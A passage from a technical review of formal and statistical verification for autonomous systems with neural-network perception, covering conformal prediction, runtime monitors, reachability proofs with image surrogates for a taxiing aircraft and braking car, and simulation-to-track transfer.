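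Watson and colleagues also give a rule for scenarios whose order is not known in advance. If each scenario has an error probability of at most ε from any permitted starting distribution, and always ends in a permitted distribution, then k scenarios in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 0.05 and ten scenarios, this bound is about 40%. The rule is valid but loose, and an expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative images for each.

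The entries in the tables are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but it could not get past four steps in two hours. Even for four steps, they had to leave out every transition with a count of zero, such as a left heading read as right. Such errors are probably rare, since none appeared in 2,101 images, but they are still possible.

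### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to compute a bound that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability. It needs no model of the network and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probabilities.

Suppose engineers run the aircraft 19 times and record the position error at one particular step of each run. In a twentieth run, the error at that step is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 20. The chance that it exceeds all 19 earlier errors is therefore at most 1 in 20. If the largest of them was 1.3 m, the new error is at most 1.3 m with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for N errors and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the error at position

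⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in increasing order, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A proof about the loop needs an error limit at every step. The simplest way to get one is to use the union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. For a 95% guarantee over 100 steps, each step may fail with a probability of 0.05/100, or 0.05%. With 1,999 runs, the rule gives position 2,000 × 0.9995 = 1,999, the largest error. With 1,998 runs, 1,999 × 0.9995 rounds up to 1,999, but there are only 1,998 errors. The engineers therefore need at least 1,999 runs, and with that minimum the limit at each step is the largest error in the sample at that step, so a single unusual image can set it.

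They could instead record only the largest error in each run. Then 19 runs would be enough for 95%, but the same limit would apply everywhere, including the easy stretches. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into a few regions, record the largest error per run in each region, and split the 5% among the regions instead of among the time steps. With three equal shares, 59 runs that visit each region are enough.

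A search program places the boundaries so that states with large errors do not loosen the limits elsewhere. An ordinary reachability tool then computes the reachable sets, allowing any error up to the limit for the region the system is in. If the errors stay within these limits throughout a run, the system stays inside the sets, so the 95% figure for the errors also applies to the system's path. The contracts and the Markov chains do not link a measured confidence to a worst-case proof in this way.

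Geng, Waite and colleagues tested the method on the simulated car that has to climb a hill, using a network that estimates the car's position from pictures of 400 by 600 pixels. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps, used 500 to place the boundaries and 1,500 to set the limits, and kept 2,000 for testing. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of a method that varies the limit over time. The limits held in 95.2% of the test runs. However, the computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the other method, because a reachable set that straddles two regions splits into branches.

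The gain almost disappeared in their second test, which used a model race car that senses its surroundings with lidar. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 m² with regions and 2.469 m² without. The proven distance from the wall rose from at most 20 cm to about 21 cm.

A 95% guarantee also allows one run in twenty to leave the reachable sets, which is too many for an airliner. Guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million would require 999,999 calibration runs, even for the version with a single limit per run.

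### When the loop leaves the calibration data

Exchangeability is easy to lose in a control loop, because the controller determines which states the system visits and therefore which images it receives. Geng, Waite and colleagues record all their calibration runs with the controller they verify. If anyone changes the controller afterwards, the calibration runs no longer represent the new runs.

This can go wrong with the network that is exact except for its sign error beyond 8 m. Suppose the engineers calibrate it with the usual steering law, from starts up to 7.5 m from the line with the nose pointing up to 10 degrees outwards. From the worst of these starts, the aircraft turns back at about 7.96 m. It never enters the faulty strip, so however many runs the engineers record, every error is zero and so is the limit.

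Now they halve both steering gains to make the ride smoother. With exact readings, the aircraft would swing out to about 8.4 m and return, so a proof based on the old error limit succeeds with the runway edge at 10 m. In the real loop, the aircraft is at 8.2 m after one second. The network outputs −8.2 m, the controller steers outwards, and the aircraft has left the runway by the end of the fourth second. The network and the starting states are the same as in the calibration runs.

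Dean and colleagues warn in their conclusion that data collected with one controller come from a different distribution than the observations of a new controller built from those data. Their guarantee avoids part of this problem by forcing the system to stay near the training states, but then it depends on the assumed smoothness.

In the hill-climbing test, Geng, Waite and colleagues trained the network on clear pictures at different contrasts, then blurred the pictures in the recorded runs used for both calibration and testing. The results show that conformal prediction still works with a network that is worse than its training suggested. The researchers present this as a test under distribution shift, but it can't show what happens when the blur arrives after calibration.

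### The part that remains unproved

The main objection to this approach is that it replaces one unproved assumption, that a surrogate's pictures match the camera's, with another, that the real errors obey the bound. The only evidence for the second assumption is a sample of pictures from conditions that somebody thought to record. Miao and colleagues call their guarantees "semi-formal" for this reason, and their method relies on experts to name the environmental factors that matter.

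Choosing the most accurate network may make the system less robust to new conditions. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that, in their setting, accuracy under the learned conditions trades off against performance when the sensor's statistics change. A network with a tight measured error bound could therefore have errors that grow quickly in new conditions.

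Defenders of the approach can reply that the assumption is at least explicit. "The position error is below 1 m" is a claim about one number, which an engineer can test, dispute and reject, as we could for TaxiNet. It is much harder to check that a generator produces every relevant picture of a runway. The system might also be able to monitor the assumption while it operates, as Seshia and colleagues proposed for assumptions about the environment.

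### Monitoring the bound in operation

The obvious monitor would compare the network's output with the truth, but the machine has a network precisely because it doesn't know the truth. Miao and colleagues therefore turn the contract round. Given an output y, they ask which states could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

If a car's network reports a gap of 40 m and the contract allows errors of up to 10 m, the true gap is between 30 and 50 m. If any gap in that range is risky, the controller acts on the most dangerous one, 30 m. Otherwise, it uses the network's estimate of 40 m.

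Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars following another vehicle in different weather and on different roads. The original system was unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to the inverse contract, which did not always contain the true state. They had learned it from data with another neural network. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) describes another way to learn such sets from data, and these contain the true value with high probability. Both safeguards are least reliable in conditions missing from their own data, where the perception network is also most likely to fail.

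Păsăreanu and colleagues use a different monitor, which checks the values of the network's internal units against a set of rules. They extracted the rules from 5,554 separate images, and each rule describes values that had always coincided with a large error in those images. One rule matched 755 of them. In operation, the system discards any image that matches a rule and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

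On the 11,108 test images, the rules rejected 1,983. The average heading error among the rest fell from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees, and the model's error probabilities fell too. But the published counts also show how much the monitor misses. TaxiNet put 3,333 of the images in the wrong heading class, and 2,190 of those, about two thirds, passed the check. Meanwhile, 840 of the rejected images had the right heading class. (The rules target errors above 1 m or 5 degrees, so they were not designed to catch every wrong class.)

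The model also assumes that each new picture has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, which makes the chance of ten rejections in a row about 3 in 100 million. But a second picture taken a moment later, under the same low sun and with the same shadow across the centreline, will usually match the same rule. The aircraft would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

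## How far the computation reaches

A proof with a surrogate, unlike one with a perception contract, has to include the networks, so their size matters. Even if the image generator produced exactly the pictures the camera would take, the proof could still fail, because the computation might take too long or return bounds too loose to be useful.

### What the theory rules out

A ReLU unit outputs max(x, 0), so it is either off (outputs zero) or on (passes x through). If we fix which units are on, the network becomes one linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether any input in a box breaks the property. But n units have 2^n on-off patterns. The taxiing network and its generator together have 1,056 hidden units, which allows about 10^318 patterns.

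The 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. An input that breaks the property is easy to confirm, but no known method is fast in every case at finding one or showing that none exists. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) names this result among the reasons for doubt about verifying very large networks.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Over a small cell of starting states, simple bounds usually show that most units are always on or always off. If 20 units remain uncertain, there are about a million on-off patterns to check, and if 40 remain, about a trillion. The difficulty therefore depends on the size of the cell as well as the size of the network.

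A second theorem, about the loop, is that no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it ever reaches a given state. A hybrid system, such as a braking system that changes mode, combines continuous motion with sudden switches. Verification tools avoid the undecidable general case by limiting the time span and accepting over-approximations. With a fixed number of steps, linear equations of motion and ReLU networks, the number of patterns is finite, so an algorithm can decide whether the system reaches the state. Neither theorem rules out a proof for the taxiing aircraft or the braking car.

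### Two sources of surplus

Cai and colleagues divide the surplus in the cell-by-cell procedure into two kinds. One-step error arises within a single pass through the loop, when the tool does not keep track of how the command depends on the state. In the earlier taxiing example, this error made the bounds on the next heading about twice as wide as the true range. Multi-step error comes from rounding the result up to whole cells after each pass.

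Rounding distorts the result most when the system moves only a little in each step. The grid for the braking car has 100 intervals of distance and 100 of speed, so each cell is 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Suppose a car is 59.4 to 60 m from the obstacle, moving at no more than 0.3 m/s and braking at 5 m/s². One step of 0.05 s removes 0.25 m/s, so a car that started at 0.3 m/s is still moving at 0.05 m/s. That speed falls in the lowest row of cells, so the tool shades the row's full speed range, up to 0.3 m/s again.

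The same car has rolled 1.5 cm, just over the boundary into the next cell, which is 58.8 to 59.4 m from the obstacle. The tool shades that whole cell too. At the next step, the tool computes the car's motion from the edge of the new cell nearest the obstacle, at 0.3 m/s, and the car crosses another boundary. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the shaded region has reached the obstacle 60 m away, although the real car would have stopped within 2 cm.

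The figure of 5 m/s² is only an illustration. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the benchmark's car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² when the controller commands no braking and at 7.93 m/s² at full braking. The car needs to decelerate at more than 6 m/s² to clear a row of cells in one step. Cai and colleagues found that the procedure failed for every cell on the grid, including one like the cell in the example.

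### Keeping the state and the command together

Cai and colleagues reduce the one-step error by composing the equations of motion with the networks, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly instead of first computing a separate range of commands.

For small angles, the aircraft's heading one second later is about θ + φ, where φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. In the earlier example, θ has a range of 0.5 degrees and φ a range of 0.37 degrees, so adding them as if they were independent gives a range of 0.87 degrees. If we substitute the expression for φ first, the next heading is 0.56θ − 0.74p, and its range is only 0.43 degrees.

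The simpler of two ways to do this with a real network is to add the equations of motion as a final layer and give everything to a standard verifier. This failed on the taxiing aircraft because the verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts with rough bounds and tightens them later. Its first bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite.

The other way uses nnenum, a tool that divides the cell into pieces on which the network is exactly linear and keeps the formula for each piece. Cai and colleagues then replace the sine and tangent with straight-line approximations and add the largest possible error of each. This works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

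From one starting cell, the original method shaded 18 possible next cells and composition shaded 13. On the full taxiing problem, the shaded region stopped changing at 661 of the 16,384 cells with the original method and at 383 with composition.

### Rounding less often

Unrolling reduces the multi-step error by chaining several steps of the loop into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. For two steps, this network contains two copies each of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion, and each step has its own latent variables. The tool still has to check the intermediate states for safety.

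With two steps unrolled, the final region for the taxiing aircraft shrank to 240 cells, while the original method's region was 175% larger. On the standard problem, this difference doesn't change the result, since all three methods' regions settle near the centreline. It did change the result when Cai and colleagues reduced the margin by doubling the width and height of the cells and starting the aircraft up to 9 m from the line. The original method and composition alone then could not rule out the aircraft leaving the taxiway within three seconds, but the two-step method proved that it stays on. In another test, with a less thoroughly trained controller, composition alone was enough and only the original method failed.

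The extra precision took a lot of computing time. For the taxiing problem, composition alone took 51 hours, and unrolling a second step took 3,955 hours, about 165 days on one machine. The number of linear pieces can double with every unit that is neither always on nor always off, and a second copy of the networks adds many more such units. The exponential growth behind the NP-completeness result therefore appears in practice, even for a network whose input images are only 8 by 16 pixels.

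The braking car's networks are too large for the exact method and contain functions other than ReLU. But its equations of motion are linear, so the simpler form of composition works. The time grew much more slowly, from 125 GPU-hours for one step to 169 for two and 374 for three. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. Cai and colleagues used several kinds, so the times are only a rough guide.)

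### Slower control, easier proof

Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each of the 10,000 braking cells to find the unsafe ones, then tried to prove the rest safe. At the controller's normal rate of 20 commands a second (20 Hz), 3,868 cells remained undecided even with three steps unrolled. They then repeated the analysis with slower controllers:

| Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, one step | Two steps | Three steps | Undecided after three |
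|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz. The table follows its main text.)

The car drives slightly worse when the controller runs less often, with the number of unsafe cells rising by 1.7% at 10 Hz and 4.4% at 5 Hz. Yet the analysis proves far more cells safe at these rates, because the car's speed and distance change more between roundings.

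The time between roundings explains most of the differences in how many cells the tool proves safe. The tool proves 384 cells safe with two steps at 20 Hz and 390 with one step at 10 Hz, both of which take 0.1 s. It proves 2,892 with two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 with one step at 5 Hz, both of which take 0.2 s. The count at 20 Hz jumps when the tool unrolls a third step because three steps take 0.15 s. In that time the car loses at least 0.38 m/s even without a braking command, so it always leaves its row of speed cells.

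The comparison is more useful as evidence about the undecided cells at 20 Hz than as a reason to fit a car with a slower controller to make the proof easier. If a slightly worse controller is provably safe when starting from most of those cells, the faster one is probably safe too, and the analysis is failing to prove it.

### Deciding every cell

Akinwande and colleagues confirmed this in 2026 by deciding all 10,000 cells using the same greyscale surrogate at 20 Hz. They proved 6,536 safe and found counterexamples in the other 3,464. Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided, all but one were safe.

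Their procedure starts with falsification, which uses random runs to find the unsafe cells with little computation. For each remaining cell, it follows a separate box of states forward until the highest possible speed in the box is zero, without needing to round the box to the grid between steps. This forward analysis alone proved 2,208 cells safe, whereas the one-step method of Cai and colleagues had proved none.

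If the box grows too large, the program tightens the bounds or splits the cell into smaller ones (up to 36, or 144 for three of the cells). This settled another 551 cells. Unrolling, the main remedy of Cai and colleagues, settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why. A backward analysis settled the remaining 3,774 by computing which states could still lead to a collision in the time left and checking that the forward box contains none of them.

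The whole computation took 1,043 GPU-hours. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 hours, or under 14 seconds each. The cells they had left undecided took about 1,030 hours, or 16 minutes each on average. This is long for a car with two state variables and a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale camera, but the cells are independent, so a hundred GPUs could finish in half a day.

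The program computes its bounds with 32-bit numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds allow for every rounding error in the software library.

### Where the network makes no difference

The cell counts overstate how well the verifiers handle vision, because many cells can be decided without any images. A car at speed v with deceleration a stops in v²/(2a) metres. At 10 m/s, the benchmark's car needs 19.8 m to stop if the controller never brakes and 6.3 m at full braking. The network therefore affects the outcome only if the obstacle is between 6.3 and 19.8 m away.

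This formula, applied to the whole grid with an allowance for the 0.05 s steps, shows that the car stops in time from about 3,800 cells whatever the network outputs. About 3,300 others contain a starting state from which the car collides even under full braking. The network matters in the remaining 2,900 or so cells, which resemble the region of uncertainty that Dreossi and colleagues computed for their braking car.

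The first of these figures is very close to the 3,774 cells that the backward analysis settled. These include all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues proved safe at 20 Hz, so their proofs at that rate probably covered only starts from which the car would have stopped anyway. But at 10 and 5 Hz they proved about 2,000 more cells safe than the formula can, so those results depend on the network.

The result from Akinwande and colleagues also holds up, because the other 2,762 cells they proved safe, nearly all of the 2,900, lie where the network matters.

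### Colour pictures and attention layers

In the colour version of the benchmark, the original generator and perception network both contain attention layers, the main component of transformers. Cai and colleagues analysed this pair at 10 Hz with three steps unrolled. They proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided after about 3,600 GPU-hours. When Akinwande and colleagues tried the original generator at 20 Hz, the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a processor built for large AI models.

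They therefore replaced both networks, using their own world model as the surrogate and a convolutional network for perception. In 550 GPU-hours, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found counterexamples in 3,498, together over 80% of the grid. Most of these are easy cells that the stopping-distance formula decides. If they include all such cells, only about 1,100 of the 2,900 cells where the network matters are settled so far.

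The program has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells, so these are not failed proofs. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour grid would take 3,600 GPU-hours, based on the greyscale run, in which the last fifth of the cells took most of the time.

Attention layers are hard to bound because their weights depend on one another. Such a layer compares the parts of a picture with one another, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes weighted averages. Suppose two parts both have the value 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The average is always 10, but a verifier that bounds the two weights separately has to allow both to be 0.4 or both to be 0.6, which gives a range of 8 to 12. The next layer starts from this overly wide range and widens it again. Akinwande and colleagues call efficient bounds for attention an open problem.

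They measured the cost by giving three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the same surrogate. The cells were in the same part of the grid, beginning with a block about 14 m from the obstacle at about 10 m/s:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
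| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Of two networks with similar size and accuracy, the one with attention has half as many cells proved. Verifying the released network takes almost an hour per cell, but its distance estimates are more than twice as accurate as those of the other two. An engineer who chose the easiest network to verify would get less accurate distance estimates, and the proof would not show this if the errors were too small to cause a collision.

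### More than two state variables

Both benchmarks have only two state variables. A grid with 100 intervals per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and 100 million for four. At the greyscale run's average time per cell, four variables would take about 10 million GPU-hours, or nearly 1,200 years on one GPU. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and they do not consider the scaling problem solved.

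A uniform grid is wasteful, because one large cell can often replace thousands of small ones. Geng and colleagues therefore begin with the whole starting set and split only the cells they can't decide. When their program has to choose which variable to split, it cuts the cell in half along each one, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two sequences of commands. It then splits along the variable with the largest total.

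The choice of splitting rule matters in CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up during the run, so a rule based only on the safety property rarely splits it. But the speed changes where the cart appears in later pictures, which widens the range of possible commands. The rule based on the safety property left 63% of the four-dimensional starting set undecided after 800 seconds. Splitting all four variables at once left 22%, and the rule based on commands left 8%.

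On a braking car with four uncertain quantities (distance, speed, brake strength and basic deceleration), the same rule left 56% undecided. Eight hundred seconds on an ordinary processor is very little computation next to a thousand GPU-hours, so this result does not show the limit of what the method can do. However, the starting distances ranged only from 6 to 8 m and the speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s, and the runs lasted only 20 steps.

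Geng and colleagues also measured where the surplus comes from. They replaced the verifier's bounds on the command with the range they found by dense sampling, so that only the equations of motion added surplus. They attributed the rest of the surplus in the full analysis to vision, meaning the surrogate and the controller's network together. Vision caused 36% to 62% of the surplus for boxes 1% as wide as the starting set, depending on the task, and 83% to 96% for boxes ten times as wide. An analysis needs large boxes to keep the computation manageable, but with a camera in the loop, these boxes also have the loosest bounds.

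More precise verifiers help, but they are slow. On the braking car, the most precise of four methods gave bounds on the robustness value about ten times narrower than the fastest method did, but it took 149 seconds per box instead of 0.13. But the fastest method certified none of the starting set on the four-dimensional CartPole problem, even after trying over 130,000 boxes. Geng and colleagues settled on a method in between, which takes one or two seconds per box.

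### The competition tools in 2026

The proofs with cameras build on tools for controllers that receive the state directly, and those tools are also limited. In the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of proved, refuted and undecided cases was essentially unchanged, although one tool was several times faster on some of them. No network had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. A companion competition, VNN-COMP, tests networks outside a control loop, and Sasaki and colleagues note that some networks analysed this way are larger than theirs.

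The competition's own CartPole problem also involves frequent control, with the controller reading the state and acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Only one tool, CORA, proved the property, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control rate loosens the bounds.

Tools can sometimes verify a system with many state variables. The competition's quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 12, six of which vary at the start. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the drone reaches and holds its target height. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 separate boxes and almost an hour to prove the same thing, and a third tool could not prove it.

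The largest camera problems in these studies are small by the standards of ordinary computer vision. Akinwande and colleagues' colour images each contain 3,072 numbers, while the 800-by-600 dashboard images in Dean and colleagues' driving tests each contain 1.44 million. AlexNet, the 2012 classifier used in Dreossi and colleagues' braking study, has about 60 million parameters, roughly 600 times as many as the convolutional network in the colour proof. A perfect surrogate for a real street would also have to be much larger than one that generates 32-by-32 images, and the verifier has to compute bounds through the surrogate as well.

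Engineers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. One competition benchmark tests this with a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It compares two controllers with the same architecture, one trained in the usual way on single states and the other on whole sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first controller safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second. JuliaReach, another tool, could prove only the second safe. Both controllers take only four numbers as input, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a network that processes camera images would gain as much, or how much accuracy it would lose.

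## Whether a result about a model holds for the real system

A surrogate proof and a simulated counterexample are both results about a model of the scene. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from a guarantee about a model to one about the real system as an implication:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

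A surrogate proof establishes only the first condition. The second is a claim about the world, for instance that the images the camera takes in operation resemble the training images. If that claim is false, the proof is still correct, but we can't conclude anything about the real system from it.

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Safety was the most common guarantee, but sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. The share may also be low partly because the papers cover cyber-physical systems in general, not just those with learned perception.

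### Checking one run or infinitely many

An engineer can replay a counterexample with a real vehicle and see whether the vehicle fails. Tests with a real car can't confirm a proof, because a proof for even one cell of the braking grid covers infinitely many runs and each test checks only one. A crash in a test that started in that cell would, however, show that the proof doesn't hold for the real car.

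A counterexample can be replayed on the real system only if somebody can reproduce its conditions. A test team can arrange a distance, a speed and often the light, but not a latent value of 0.007, so a counterexample found with a GAN may be impossible to stage. Counterexamples from the colour world model of Akinwande and colleagues are easier to stage because the latent variable is the sun's altitude, and the team could wait for the right time of day. However, the analysis lets the sun jump between steps, and a counterexample that depends on such a jump can't be staged.

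Akinwande and colleagues recompute each failing run in higher-precision arithmetic before they accept it. This guards against rounding errors, but the images still come from the surrogate.

### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, replayed simulated cases with a real car. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and used VerifAI to vary when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian.

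Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated this requirement. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Two had failed in simulation (F), three were safe but near cases that failed (M), and two were safe and surrounded by other safe cases (S).

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
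|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs of the failing cases on the track, five were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the safe cases, 14 stayed safe (93.3%).

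Discarding a counterexample takes many safe replays, even though a single failure is enough to confirm it. The collision in F1 happened in the first run, but in the fourth the car never came closer than 6.19 m. An engineer who had seen only the fourth run might have dismissed a real failure as a flaw of the simulator. If each replay of a real failure had a 5 in 8 chance of reproducing it, three safe replays in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

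Setting up the scenario for those replays took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took them another half day. The researchers chose not to replay a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment made them harder to reproduce.

The agreement rates are rough because they come from one scenario. Even if we treat the eight runs of F1 and F2 as independent, they are compatible with any true failure rate between about 25% and 91%.

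The study is also weak evidence about perception. Apollo detected obstacles with neural networks that processed lidar data, so differences between rendered and real camera images probably mattered little. Fremont and colleagues attribute only one of the six unsafe track runs to perception. That run was the collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attribute another run to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and the other four to planning, where the car alternated between giving way and going first. Their diagnosis covers only the track runs, so we don't know whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons.

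A single simulated distance can be a poor guide to what happens on the track. Case M3 had the second-largest distance in simulation, 5.85 m, yet one track run came within 1.94 m. The case had been classed as marginal because similar settings failed in simulation, and those failures were a better warning than its own robustness value.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and track

Some of the disagreement came from the test equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate this from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues entered the timings they had measured in four track runs into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times.

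The Skorokhod distance measures the worst deviation between two of the car's paths, in space or time. Two paths have a distance of 1 if they are identical except for one point 1 m apart or a delay of one second. The average distance between the real path and its simulations was between 5 and 11. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from each other, by an average of between 1.1 and 3.7, because the driving software did not behave identically each time.

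If this distance were small enough, a safety margin from simulation would carry over to the track. In case S1, the simulated car stayed 2.95 m clear of the 2.5 m limit, but in one track run the distance between the real and simulated paths was 5.85, which could eliminate the whole margin. All three track runs of S1 were safe, but nobody could have deduced this from the simulation. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was accurate enough to find useful tests but not to derive guarantees for the real car.

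### The evidence from world models

Akinwande and colleagues write that researchers have shown that failures found in world models transfer to real systems. They cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), but that study did not test whether such failures transfer.

Ward and colleagues trained a world model on successful runs of a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to handle cables in a data centre. The model predicts the next camera images and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. A monitor raises an alarm when the uncertainty passes a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal prediction. They tested the monitor on 16 recorded runs, seven normal and nine failures, mainly dropped cables. It classified 92% correctly, averaged over 32 choices of calibration runs.

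The 92% is not a transfer rate, because nobody searched this world model for a failure and then tried to reproduce it on the robot. The result may be more useful for the second condition in Li and colleagues' implication, because a monitor of this kind could detect when operation no longer resembles the training data. Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may also trigger the monitor.

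### Distance to the nearest generated picture

Proofs with a surrogate need a different kind of check, since nobody can replay all their cases. Katz and colleagues ask how much of the camera's output their generator covers. For each training image oᵢ, recorded in state xᵢ, they compute

dᵢ = min ‖g(xᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖ over all permitted z

For the i-th training image, dᵢ is the distance from the recorded image to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same state. The same kind of verifier that bounds the steering angle can find this distance. The recall at a distance r is the share of training images with dᵢ ≤ r.

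Recall is the right thing to measure for a safety proof, because the proof may not cover a camera picture that the generator can't produce. Generated pictures that the camera would never take only make the proof harder.

Katz and colleagues plot the results rather than reporting a single score. The small generator trained to copy the convolutional one had shorter distances than the one trained directly against the discriminator. Its worst match was a picture from near the edge of the state space, in which the runway's edge line had a slightly different angle. The other generator's worst match lacked large sections of a centreline dash, so the measure detected the mode collapse visible in that generator's pictures. The measure also showed no significant loss when the researchers cut the latent range to ±0.8.

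The measure works well for comparing generators. It is less useful as evidence about a real runway, because the "real" images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and had already been used to train the generator. A high recall therefore doesn't show how closely the generator matches new images or photographs.

A short distance between pictures also doesn't guarantee similar steering. The same distance can come from one badly wrong pixel or from a slight error in all 128, and the controller's network may respond quite differently to the two. A proof could allow for this by covering every picture within a distance r of a generated one, and Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with noise as future work. But r would have to be small, because a large r also includes pictures with part of the centreline missing, as it does for certificates around single images. The generator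 would have to be very accurate for this to help.

In tests of the whole control loop from nine starting positions, the simulated aircraft followed similar paths with X-Plane's images and with generated ones. This is a more direct check than measuring the distance between images, but it samples only nine runs, while the proof covers thousands of cells.

### Scores for the braking pictures

Akinwande and colleagues measured surrogates on frames that were not used to train their world models. They used the root mean square error of the pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures.

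| Pictures | Surrogate | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Small GAN of Katz and colleagues | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

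The braking GANs roughly reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. This matters for the strongest result so far, the complete analysis of the grey braking grid, because that analysis uses the GAN with a similarity of 0.449. The grid for the more faithful colour model still has undecided cells.

The braking comparison gave the world models an advantage. The colour model received the sun's altitude for each frame, while the GANs generated their images with every latent variable at the centre of its range. The recall measure would have let the GANs use their best latent values. The frames also came from the recordings made for the colour world model, and the GANs may have learned from rather different scenes, since their training data is unpublished. On the taxiway, the small GAN had the advantage because it had learned from a network that had already seen the test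 frames, but it still scored lower.

All these frames are simulated, and Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step. They state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". A similarity of 0.823 can't replace such a guarantee, because it is an average over frames and a crash may depend on a few of them.

### The conditions inside the proofs

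Even a perfect surrogate can only reproduce the conditions in its data. Katz and colleagues recorded their 10,000 images along a 200 m stretch of one simulated runway, beginning about 300 m from the runway's start. They leave other weather and times of day to future work.

A painted marking at about 110 m and a runway crossing beyond 1,350 m caused errors in other taxiing networks, and both would have been outside that stretch. The guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway therefore applies only if the markings are of the same kind for the whole run.

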